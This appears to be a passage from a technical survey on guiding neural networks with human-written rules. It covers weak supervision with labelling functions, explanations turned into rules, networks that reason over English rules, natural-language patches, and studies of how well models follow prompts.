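*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple formula for this case. Each rule has a score equal to twice its accuracy minus 1, so a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. For each pair of rules, m is the share of comments on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the rules make their mistakes independently, m equals the product of the two scores. Two accurate rules agree often because both are usually right. The program can calculate m for all three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown scores.

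| Pair of rules | Comments on which they agree | m |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and "you" | 660 | 0.32 |
| Reporting and exclamation | 580 | 0.16 |
| "You" and exclamation | 540 | 0.08 |

The reporting rule's score is √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for the "you" rule and 60% for the exclamation rule.

For the comment "He called you an idiot and he owes you an apology!", the reporting rule votes "keep" and the other two vote "remove", so a majority vote would remove it. But if the right verdict is "keep", the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, and if it is "remove", the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability of "keep" is therefore 0.108 / 0.150, or 72%. The system gives the network this probability as the label, so doubtful labels count for less in training than confident ones.

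The method has to assume that rules are generally better than chance, because three rules that were wrong 90%, 70% and 60% of the time would agree exactly as often as hers. It also needs a lot of data when the rules are poor. If the "you" and exclamation rules had agreed on 520 comments instead of 540, which could easily happen by chance, the formula would put the reporting rule's accuracy above 100%. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many groups of three.

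Rules that make the same mistakes cause worse problems. Ratner and colleagues describe ten labelling functions, of which five are independent and 99% accurate, and five are no better than a coin toss but always vote the same way. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the good ones 50%. A volunteer could easily cause this by writing five versions of the same word list. Snorkel's model therefore also estimates which functions are correlated and gives them less weight. Snorkel fits this model by repeated adjustment, not by the formula above.

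### Training on the votes

Snorkel finally trains an ordinary network on the estimated labels, because rules usually cover only some of the cases. One sentence in the chemical test described a muscle disease, myasthenia gravis, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 labelling functions abstained on it, but the trained network classified it correctly. On that task, the network raised recall from 30.4% for the functions' combined vote to 54.3%. Precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%, but F1 rose from 38.5 to 45.3, close to the 47.3 of a network trained on hand labels. In a second task, finding married couples in news articles, the network did worse than the combined vote, with an F1 of 54.2 compared with 57.4.

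Rules can also apply to a different kind of data than the network takes as input. Radiologists helped write functions that assigned labels based on the text of X-ray reports, and the researchers used those labels to train a network that takes only the X-ray images as input. Its performance came fairly close to that of a network trained on hand labels.

Ratner and colleagues tested the system on biomedical researchers at a two-day workshop. They invited 15 people, one of whom declined to write functions. All could program in Python, and 40% had little or no experience of machine learning. The participants had 2.5 hours of a seven-hour teaching day to write functions for the married-couples task. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on 2,500 labels from paid online workers, about as many as one person could produce in seven hours.

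The participants' models had an average F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for hand labelling, and 8 of the 14 matched or beat the hand-labelled models. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. The rarity of married couples in the data probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. Only about 8% of the examples described one, so 2,500 random labels would have included only about 200 such cases, whereas a rule that searches for the word "husband" can find them directly.

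The longer version of *Snorkel* adds that participants wrote a median of ten functions, typically two lines long. The weakest participants had trouble writing rules for negative cases, such as evidence that two people are not married, because these are less natural to express. The best performers had a master's degree or doctorate, strong programming skills and some experience of machine learning. The participants were specialists in other fields, but their results are little guide to how well an ordinary user like the volunteer would do.

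The comparison with hand labelling has also become less favourable to rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) notes that weak-supervision methods generally use some correct labels to decide when to stop training and choose settings. On most of its datasets, a network trained directly on those labels did better than the weak-supervision methods once there were more than ten per class. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the standard tests were too easy. They measured how many hand labels a network needs before the rules stop helping. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six older tests, but more than 1,000 to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. For finding unfair clauses in terms of service, where a law graduate student on the team wrote the rules, even all 200 available labels were too few. The volunteer's filter has only two classes, so she might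 do as well by labelling comments for an afternoon, unless the insults she wants to catch are very rare.

Language models now do some of the work of labelling functions. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), for example, a language model classifies each doubtful case in context, whereas Snorkel would have combined votes from labelling functions. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) describes several such systems, including some in which people check a selection of the labels.

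### Learning from a labeller's reasons

Labelling functions are programs, so most people can't write them. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to label an example and add a sentence saying why. Their system, BabbleLabble, turns the sentence into labelling functions.

A parser with 200 hand-written templates finds every reading it can of the volunteer's explanation, skipping words it doesn't know. Suppose she marks "He called you an idiot and he owes you an apology" as "keep" and explains, "because 'called' comes right before 'you'". The parser might interpret "right" as "immediately", as she intended, or as "to the right". It might also skip so many words that the resulting function keeps every comment.

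Filters then remove bad readings. Each explanation comes with an example, so the system runs each function on that example and drops any that gives the wrong label. Here "called" is not to the right of "you", so the system drops that reading. Other filters remove functions that label everything the same way or duplicate another function. From each explanation, the system keeps only the function that applies to the fewest examples. In the married-couples task, 30 explanations produced 156 functions, of which 10% were correct readings. The filters left 19, of which 84% were correct. Snorkel's method then combines their outputs into training labels.

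The researchers compared 30 explanations with increasing numbers of plain labels on three tasks.

| Task | F1 from 30 explanations | Plain labels with the nearest F1 | Labels per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in the news | 50.1 | 3,000 (F1 41.8) to 10,000 (55.0) | over 100 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 1,000 (41.9) | about 33 |
| Proteins affected by certain enzymes | 47.3 | 150 (46.8) | about 5 |

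Thirty explanations took as long to write as 60 labels, so the time saved is half what these ratios suggest. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) replaced the hand-written parser with a language model. It cites another system in which one explanation was worth 13 to 30 labels.

The three tasks also drew their explanations from very different people. Ten graduate students wrote the explanations about married couples. For the chemical task, someone translated existing Python functions into English, so this result is little evidence of what people write spontaneously. Only the protein task used specialists with minimal programming experience, who would find such a system most useful. An explanation replaced the fewest labels on that task, and the ordinary method was already ahead with 300 labels.

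When an explanation failed to produce a correct function, human error was the cause only 2% of the time. Usually the parser didn't recognise the wording. But when the researchers simulated a perfect parser by hand, average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. An explanation gives a good starting point, but the exact rule in it is often not the best one. One rule that looked for "husband" just before the first person's name was 13.6% accurate, while a version that looked before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate.

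### Losing track of the rules

With all these methods, the finished network contains no copy of the rule. In BabbleLabble, the final model was a simple statistical classifier with features the researchers could inspect. Two of the phrases it relied on most in the chemical task were "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of". Nobody had mentioned any of those words in an explanation; the classifier had learned them from examples that the rules had labelled. Its F1 was 4.3 points higher on average than when the researchers used the rules' votes directly. Training on the labels is meant to let the classifier go beyond the rules, but it also means that the explanations no longer describe how the system decides.

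The network may also break a rule that its author considers absolute. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) notes that adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the constraint. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), a network trained to imitate a path while obeying a logical rule to avoid an obstacle still broke the rule slightly, because the example path conflicted with the rule. Giving the rule four times the weight solved this, but someone had to notice the violation first. *DeepSaDe* (2023) changes the network and its training so that a constraint holds for every possible input, but the constraint has to be a logical condition on the network's inputs and outputs. The volunteer's rule would be hard to put in this form, since a network that takes raw text has no input for "quotes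 somebody".

A network that can depart from a rule is sometimes better than the rule, as the myasthenia gravis sentence shows, but useful departures are hard to tell from harmful ones. If the volunteer's network removes a quotation, she can look up how her three rules voted on similar comments, rewrite one and train again. She can't see, however, whether the network removed it because of a rule, a stray correlation or a wrong label. In the system that Burges and colleagues built, by contrast, the written patterns are the model. It runs each new pattern over labelled examples and shows the user where the pattern fails, so the user can correct the pattern that caused the mistake.

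Researchers are still trying to extract readable rules from trained classifiers, as Towell and Shavlik did with NofM. *J-Miner* (2026) approximates a language-model classifier's outputs on each task with a weighted rule over 16 variables. Applying the rule without the original classifier requires a second, smaller network to detect which variables are present in the text.

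## Networks that read rules as sentences, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, researchers began giving networks rules as sentences in the input, together with the case to decide, instead of training each rule into the weights. A person could then change a rule without retraining the network. The network first has to learn how to apply rules it has never seen.

### Rules as hints

*Nudging Neural Conversational Model with Domain Knowledge* (Lee, 2018) added written rules to a chatbot that chooses each reply from a fixed list. Such chatbots often learn the wrong pattern from a small set of example conversations. If the system's previous message was "I'm on it" in every example where a user changes a restaurant booking, the network may learn to ask "is there anything else to update?" whenever it has just written "I'm on it", whatever the user typed. A person can easily see that the reply should depend on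 the user's request.

Some of Lee's rules pair a user's message with a suitable reply, and others pair one system message with the one that should follow it. The network converts every sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. It then calculates how closely the user's message matches each rule's condition, and how closely each available reply matches each rule's conclusion. Suppose there are two rules, and the message matches their conditions at 0.8 and 0.2. A reply that matches their conclusions at 0.9 and 0.3 gets a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The network uses these scores only as hints, combining them with the rest of the conversation, and training determines how much they count.

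Lee wrote 16 to 20 rules for each of three functions of an in-car assistant, spending less than half an hour on each function. The network had to pick the right reply out of ten. With the rules, its accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for weather, from 49% to 63% for navigation and from 58% to 66% for the calendar. The network with rules needed only 100 to 300 training conversations to do as well as one without rules trained on about 800.

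Lee used ordinary sentences because learning to write in a formal language takes time, but nobody else wrote rules for the test. Lee also didn't try new rules on a network that had finished training. The method only compares sentences for similarity, so it can't combine two rules to reach a conclusion that neither states.

### Drawing conclusions from English rules

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained networks they called RuleTakers to combine rules. They presented this as a new way to pursue the goal of McCarthy's Advice Taker without the formal logic that had made such systems hard to build.

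A program generated the training material. It first made up no more than 16 facts and nine rules, written in logic, about a few characters such as Alan and Bob. It then applied the rules until nothing new followed, which gave every provable conclusion and its proof. From these results it chose statements for the network to judge, half true and half false. Finally, it used templates to turn everything into English sentences, such as "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". If the facts include "Bob is big", then "Bob is green" is true, and its proof takes two steps.

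Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if nothing in the text proves it. This can clash with ordinary reading. If the text contains only the rule that a car without petrol doesn't work, the correct answer under this assumption is that the car doesn't work, because no fact shows that it has petrol.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 70,000 of these examples and tested it on sets of facts and rules that were not in its training data. They limited each network's training to proofs up to a certain length, then tested it on proofs of up to five steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

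| Steps in the proof | Trained on 0 steps | Trained on up to 1 | Trained on up to 2 | Trained on up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stated in the text) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

On long proofs, the network trained only on zero-step proofs scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. It had learned to answer "false" to anything the text didn't state outright, and most of the statements that needed long proofs were true. Training on proofs of up to three steps was enough for the network to handle proofs of four and five steps.

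Clark and colleagues also tested controllability directly by deleting sentences from RuleTaker's input one at a time and checking whether its answers changed as they should. When they removed a sentence that a true conclusion depended on, the network changed its answer to "false" 81% of the time, whereas a logic program would have done so every time. When they removed an irrelevant sentence, the answer stayed the same in over 99% of cases.

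The next test used rules that people had written by hand or for other purposes. One set was a textbook puzzle about which birds can fly, with exceptions for ostriches and wounded birds. The other four described electrical circuits in increasing detail. The network trained on proofs of up to five steps scored at least 97.5% on two versions of the bird puzzle and over 90% on three of the circuit sets, though it had seen none of the vocabulary in training. On the most detailed circuit set it scored 76.7%, while the network trained on single-step proofs scored 97.5%. Most of the errors involved a type of question that the program generating the training data had hardly ever produced, so nobody could have predicted them by reading the rules.

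Wording mattered even more. The researchers paid online workers to rephrase facts and rules, producing text such as "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." The best network trained only on template-based English answered 66.6% of questions about the rephrased text correctly, and only 25% of those that needed four reasoning steps. A network also trained on other rephrased examples got 98.8% right. The workers were members of the public, but they reworded rules generated by a program, which is easier than writing correct and complete rules.

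The rules were also very simple. Each could contain only one variable, as in "if someone is big, then they are rough". That was an advance on KBANN, which allowed no variables, but McCarthy's rule needed three (x, y and z).

Clark and colleagues left open whether their networks were really reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded that a similar network, BERT, was not reasoning. They generated simple logic problems with two programs. The rules-first program picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. The answers-first program decided which statements should be true and then made up facts and rules to fit. Either program could produce any problem of this kind, and correct reasoning would work equally well on both sets.

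BERT correctly answered at least 95% of problems generated by the same program as its training data. But when trained on rules-first problems, it correctly answered only 57% of the six-step answers-first problems, and when trained on answers-first problems, it correctly answered 53% of the two-step rules-first ones. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

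They traced part of the failure to the number of rules. The more rules a problem has, the more likely a given statement is to be provable. In the rules-first set, about half the statements were true in problems with 38 rules, but 93% were true in problems with 80, so a network could do well by partly relying on the count. Removing this clue from the training data raised accuracy from 57% to 68%, but there were far too many other clues to remove them all. A network like this could give good answers for years and then fail when someone's rules had different proportions from those in its training data.

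These scores come from small models that newer ones have replaced, and researchers now test much longer proofs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports failures on chains of more than ten steps, with rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language.

### Combining a stated rule with stored knowledge

A RuleTaker needed the text to state every relevant fact, but people who correct each other leave most of what they know unsaid. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa to fill such gaps with knowledge stored in its weights. For example, the network wrongly rejects "A whale has a belly button", and a user responds by adding "A mammal has a belly button". The text doesn't state that a whale is a mammal, but the network may have learned that in pretraining, and it can then answer correctly.

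The researchers generated about 31,000 training examples from databases of general knowledge. In half of them they left out the linking fact, the equivalent of "a whale is a mammal". Without these examples, the network learned to answer "false" whenever the link was missing. They then tested it on new subjects:

- Without the rule or the linking fact, it was right 65.2% of the time.
- With the rule but not the linking fact, it was right 88.8% of the time.
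- With both, it was right 99.7% of the time.

Talmor and colleagues could also predict when a stated rule would fail. They separately asked the network questions such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish. When the network answered all the questions for an example correctly, it applied the rule correctly 99.7% of the time. When it answered them all incorrectly, it did so 13% of the time. Adding the correct facts wherever the network had been wrong raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%. A user whose correction has no effect could likewise ask the network about each thing the correction assumes.

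The network used false statements as readily as true ones. In one test, the text gave the size of a group, such as the four Beatles, and named that many members. The network had to reject anyone else, which it did 99.7% of the time. When the researchers put false names on the list, such as Mick Jagger as a Beatle, it still counted them. They warned that users who teach such a system false rules and facts could spread misinformation, and that someone would have to monitor and curate what users add. They also advised against relying on models of that accuracy for medical advice.

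A sentence in the input affects only the question it comes with, so a lasting correction has to be stored. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that keeps users' corrections in a searchable list and adds the most relevant ones to each new question. TeachMe also shows the statements its answer relies on. If it answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are magnetic metal, the user can add that pennies are made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper. The second correction then helps TeachMe answer a question about a copper pan.

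Eight people from the researchers' institute each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In one of the seven, a stored sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns led the system to decide that penguins have gills. In a larger test with simulated users, the system most often failed because its search didn't find the relevant correction. TeachMe also had no way to settle disagreements between users, so it could not have dealt with the false teaching that Talmor and colleagues warned about.

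### Asking the user for a missing rule

TeachMe's users had to find the mistake themselves. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead presents CORGI, a system that identifies what knowledge it lacks and prompts the user for it. CORGI handles commands to a personal assistant, such as "If it snows at night, wake me early because I don't want to be late for work."

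Someone who asks to be woken early if it snows probably doesn't want to get up for a light dusting, or on a day off. For a nearly identical command, Arabshahi and colleagues' annotators wrote out the unstated assumptions as "more than two inches" and "it is a working day". These assumptions depend on the reason given in the command, since someone who wanted to see snow for the first time would be happy to get up for a flurry. The researchers collected 160 commands with an "if", a "then" and a "because". Of these, 83 began with something a phone can detect, such as the weather or an email, and 77 with some other everyday event.

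CORGI translates the three parts of a command into logic and tries to prove that the action will achieve the goal. It starts from the goal, getting to work on time, and looks for a rule with that conclusion. It then tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. With the right rules, it would find this chain:

1. More than two inches of snow causes traffic.
2. Traffic makes the journey to work longer.
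3. With a longer journey, the user has to leave earlier to arrive on time.
4. If the user wakes up earlier, they will leave earlier.

Any condition in the proof that the user didn't mention, such as the two inches, is an unstated assumption.

CORGI had only 228 hand-written facts and rules, so it often lacked one that the proof needed. It then asked the user a question in a fixed form, such as "How do I know if I get to work on time?" for the snow command. If the user answers, "If I leave the house earlier," CORGI stores this as a new rule and tries to prove that the user will leave earlier. If it has no rule for that either, it asks again, and the user might answer, "If you wake me up early." Waking the user early is the action in the command, so the proof is complete.

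Neither answer covers how much snow there is or what day it is. CORGI asks only about the steps between the goal and the action, so it can complete a proof without finding the assumptions it was designed to find. The researchers give a real example of a successful conversation about a reminder to bring an umbrella. The user's answers linked the reminder to staying dry but didn't mention being outdoors, which the annotators had listed as an assumption.

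Arabshahi and colleagues distinguish four ways an exchange can turn out:

- The user understands the question but doesn't know the answer. This hardly ever happened, because the commands were about everyday life.
- The user misunderstands the question. One command asked for a reminder to close the windows before a thunderstorm, to keep the home dry. Asked "How do I know if 'I keep my home dry'?", one person answered "if the floor is not wet". This is a sensible reply to the question, but CORGI needed a cause of dryness, and the answer gave a sign of it.
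- The user gives a good answer, but CORGI can't use it. One person explained that a reminder about a water shut-off would let them fill bottles. CORGI's parser expected this in two separate steps, so the proof failed. A good answer can also fail because its wording differs from that of a stored rule. To reduce this problem, CORGI uses a neural network to match phrases with similar meanings, such as "wake me up early" and "make sure I am awake early".
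- The user gives a good answer and CORGI completes the proof. For the command about the windows, 40% of the new users managed this, with answers such as "If I close the windows".

The study used ten of the commands and 28 participants. Four were experts who knew CORGI well. The other 24 were students who had never used it, mostly from engineering or computer science, with some from business or psychology. The table gives the share of commands for which CORGI completed a proof.

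| | New users | Experts on CORGI |
|---|---|---|
| Without users' answers | 0% | 0% |
| With users' answers | 15.6% | 35.0% |
| With users' answers and perfect matching of phrases | 21.6% | 45.7% |

The 0% reflects how little CORGI's small collection of rules covered. The paper's headline figure of "up to 45%" is for experts on the system, using a version in which the researchers had substituted perfect phrase matching. New users with the real system succeeded less than one time in six. They had as much common sense as the experts, but the experts knew that CORGI needed a chain of causes leading back to the command, however its question was worded. The students are only a rough guide to ordinary users, who would probably find this harder still.

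Participants taught CORGI 96 rules, of which only 31 were unique. CORGI doesn't share rules between users, partly for privacy, so each new user would have to teach it the same things. It also keeps rules that its parser has misread, and these can spoil later proofs.

In *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), some of the same researchers acknowledged that CORGI's fixed questions often confused people. Their new system, CLUE, takes over when CORGI fails. A neural network generates up to five possible explanations, and the user picks one or writes another. In a study with 29 students and recent graduates in computing or engineering, CORGI completed proofs for 65 of 288 commands and CLUE for another 23, raising the success rate from 23% to 31%. The list of options also gave people a better idea of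 what sort of answer the system needed.

### Correcting a network with a sentence

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), Murty, Manning and colleagues used written rules to correct a trained classifier. For example, if a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative doesn't recognise "the bomb" as praise, its developer can write the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." The patch should affect "The tacos were the bomb" but not "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

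One component of the network, the gate, estimates the probability g that the patch's condition is true of the review. A second component, the interpreter, reads the review together with the patch's consequence, "food is good", and gives a new verdict. The final probability that the review is positive is

g × (interpreter's probability) + (1 − g) × (original probability)

Suppose the original classifier gives the taco review a 30% chance of being positive, the gate gives 0.9 and the interpreter gives 95%. The result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%. For the review about the police, the gate might give 0.02, leaving the original prediction almost unchanged. Some patches state the label directly, such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and these need only the gate. In this form, the volunteer's rule would be "If the comment quotes an insult, then label is keep."

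The network first has to learn to use patches. Murty and colleagues trained it on artificial reviews with invented words, such as "The food at the restaurant was wug", and patches that explained them. "Wug" meant good in one example and bad in another, so the network had to read the patch to answer correctly. After this training, a developer can add, edit or delete patches without training the network again.

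The researchers wrote patches after looking at 10 to 20 of the network's errors on each task.

| Test | Original network | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and other reviews that mention stars (accuracy) | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" (accuracy) | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Clothing reviews (accuracy) | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Finding married couples in text (F1) | 65.5 | 72.9 |

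These gains are modest, but the original network was already right on most reviews. A harder test used reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, with patches specifying which should decide the verdict. With patches, the network gave the required verdict 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% without them. Where a patch didn't apply, it left 99.4% of verdicts unchanged.

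The original network needed more than 100 new labelled examples to match the patches on the star ratings and the married couples. It needed only 16 for slang, but training on those examples made it worse at recognising the slang words in their ordinary senses.

The married-couples task also showed that testing one rule at a time can be misleading. The researchers wrote seven patches, such as "If p1 is the widow of p2, then label is positive". Six of them lowered F1 when used alone, in one case to 49.4, because the gate applied each patch to sentences it didn't fit. With all seven available, the network used only the one that fitted best, which was usually a better choice. Someone who added a single accurate patch and saw the results get worse might well have deleted it.

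Because the network uses only one patch at a time, it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a rule about food. The researchers expected it to do poorly on types of patch that its training hadn't covered, such as ones that require counting. They designed the method for developers and wrote all the patches themselves.

They also tried putting the patch in front of the review, with no gate or interpreter. On the reviews with slang, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.2%. On sentences that used the same words in their ordinary senses, it fell from 100% to 70.1%, often because the network copied the verdict from the patch. A brief look at GPT-3, one of the largest language models then available, suggested it had the same problem.

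## Prompts and how non-experts write them, from 2020

Most systems that read rules as sentences needed special training to use those rules. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt many tasks from a description or a few examples typed in front of the input. Anyone who could write a sentence could now try to instruct a network, but it was hard to tell whether the network was following the instruction.

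### How a prompt changes the output

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program running the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt is the beginning of that text. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities without changing the model's weights.

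Suppose the volunteer's prompt is "Should this comment stay on the site? Answer keep or remove", followed by the comment "Calling the mayor an idiot won't mend the road." The model might give "remove" a probability of 70% and "keep" 30%. If she adds "Keep comments that quote an insult", the probability of "keep" might rise to 90%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turned this effect into a control that a user can adjust. At each step, their program calculates the probability of each token without a certain phrase in the prompt (p₀) and with it (p₁). It then uses

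log p = log p₀ + λ × (log p₁ − log p₀)

where λ is the strength the user chooses. Suppose that adding "funny" to a request for a blog post raises the probability of the token "Oh" from 1% to 4%. With λ at 0 the phrase has no effect, and with λ at 1 it has its ordinary effect. With λ at 2, the probability rises by a factor of 4 twice over, to about 16% before the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

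A prompt can contain three quite different kinds of help:

- **An instruction** describes the task, as in "remove insults, but keep comments that quote one".
- **Examples** are earlier cases with their answers. The volunteer might paste in six old comments with her verdicts, then the new comment. The model doesn't adjust its weights to fit them, as it would in training.
- **A request to reason in steps** makes the model write a chain of thought before its answer. These steps become part of the text from which it calculates the probabilities for the answer.

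The wording of such a request can greatly affect how many answers are correct. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tried seven general prompting techniques on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The model answered 83% of school mathematics problems correctly when simply asked to think step by step, but 47% when asked to recall similar problems first. These scores don't show whether the written steps reflect the real basis of the answer.

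### Training models to follow instructions

A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on many tasks, each written as an instruction with an input and the desired response. One example may ask whether a film review is positive, and another may ask for a summary of the same review. The model can't get both right unless its response depends on the instruction. The developer does this training once, and people can then give the model instructions it has never seen.

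At first, researchers wrote most of these instructions by hand. *PromptSource* (2022) describes a public collection of 2,052 English prompts that almost 50 people in 10 countries helped write for 170 datasets. Researchers trained T0, an early instruction-tuned model, on more than 60 datasets with hundreds of hand-written prompts. Developers later added training based on people's judgements of model responses.

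### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured what a prompt adds when a network also learns from labelled examples. They trained RoBERTa in two ways. In the first, they attached a classifier head, an extra layer that turns the network's internal numbers into a choice between classes. The head contains no information about what the classes mean. In the second, they turned each case into a sentence with a blank. For example, they followed a passage about marriage law with "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?" and a blank, where "yes" counted as true and "no" as false.

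Both versions adjusted their weights during training. Le Scao and Rush gave them increasing numbers of examples, from 10 up to each full dataset, and repeated every run four times, for 1,892 runs in total. They then compared how many examples each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Suppose the prompted network reaches 70% accuracy after 100 examples and the other after 350. At that level, the prompt saves 250 examples. If the gap grows steadily to 450 examples at 75% accuracy, the average gap over that range is 350. Le Scao and Rush calculated this average over all the accuracy levels that both versions reached.

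| Task | Examples a prompt was worth |
|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (MNLI) | 3,506 ± 536 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 752 ± 46 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 384 ± 378 |
| Everyday causes and effects (COPA) | 288 ± 242 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 282 ± 34 |
| Which noun does a pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 281 ± 137 |
| Does one text follow from another? (CB) | 90 ± 2 |
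| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | −424 ± 74 |

A prompt was usually worth hundreds of examples, but it hurt performance on the last task. MNLI and RTE involve much the same question, yet their figures differ by a factor of 12, so nobody could use this table to predict a prompt's value for a new task. The table also slightly favours prompts, because the researchers used the best-performing prompt for each task.

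Some of the benefit evidently came from posing the task as a sentence to complete, whatever the sentence meant, so these numbers don't measure only the value of what the prompt's author knew. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, the prompt for MNLI was still worth 3,355 examples, although on RTE the benefit disappeared. Different sensible prompts for the same task also usually did about equally well.

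### Misleading prompts that work

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) investigated this question by writing prompts that no sensible person would use. The model had to say whether one text follows from another, as in RTE. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". They wrote more than 30 prompts of five types.

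| Type of prompt | Example of the wording |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Misleading, similar task | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Empty | No added words |

They first gave models a few labelled examples along with the prompts. All the models, including GPT-3 with its 175 billion weights, learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. The models did far worse with empty prompts, and results with misleading prompts varied by model. The answer words mattered more than the rest of the prompt. With the best instructive prompt and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 percentage points.

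Without examples, most of the models did little better than guessing, and only the instruction-tuned T0 models were accurate enough to test. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, did better on average with instructive prompts than with any other type. But it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a question about whether the text was grammatical. All the texts were grammatical, so following the second prompt would have meant always answering yes, which would have scored 52.7%. With a complaint about the grammar of Middle English as the prompt, T0++ scored 72%.

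The prompts had some effect, since the models did so badly with empty ones. The models may have recognised a familiar kind of task from the pair of texts and the yes/no answers, and done that task whatever the words between them meant. Examples in a prompt can work similarly. Webson and Pavlick cite experiments by Min and colleagues in which models did as well with wrongly labelled examples as with correct ones, probably because the examples mainly showed what kinds of inputs and answers the task involved.

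This helps someone with a clumsy prompt and an ordinary task, but it is a problem for the volunteer, whose rule about quotations differs from what a model would probably do by default. A model could score well on ordinary insults without using her rule. Webson and Pavlick warned that ordinary users could easily believe a model was following their instructions when it wasn't.

### What changed in later models

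A stricter test is to ask a model for something its training discourages. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such tasks in Chinese and English. Some required code without comments, a set number of spelling mistakes, or ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraphs. Others told the model to answer a certain number of easy questions wrongly. T0++ had given correct answers under the wrong instructions, so tasks that require wrong answers are a good way to check whether later models have improved.

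On these tasks in English, o3-mini scored 94 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4 scored 90. Both models reason in writing before they answer. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 31, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons first scored 58, and the version that doesn't scored 22. The best English score across all the tasks was 76. Newer models have since replaced all of these and would probably do better. The researchers claim only that asking for a fixed number of mistakes shows whether a model can follow an unusual instruction, not that anyone needs such answers.

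The meaning of a prompt therefore matters much more than it did, but irrelevant features still have an effect. Batorski and colleagues had one model write prompts unrelated to a task and used a filter to reject any that mentioned the task. They tried the rest on labelled questions, had the model rewrite the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. With the winning prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven sets of questions. The best of the seven general techniques averaged 60%, and prompts that another program had optimised for each task averaged 68%. On one set of difficult science questions, gibberish did as well as the readable unrelated prompts.

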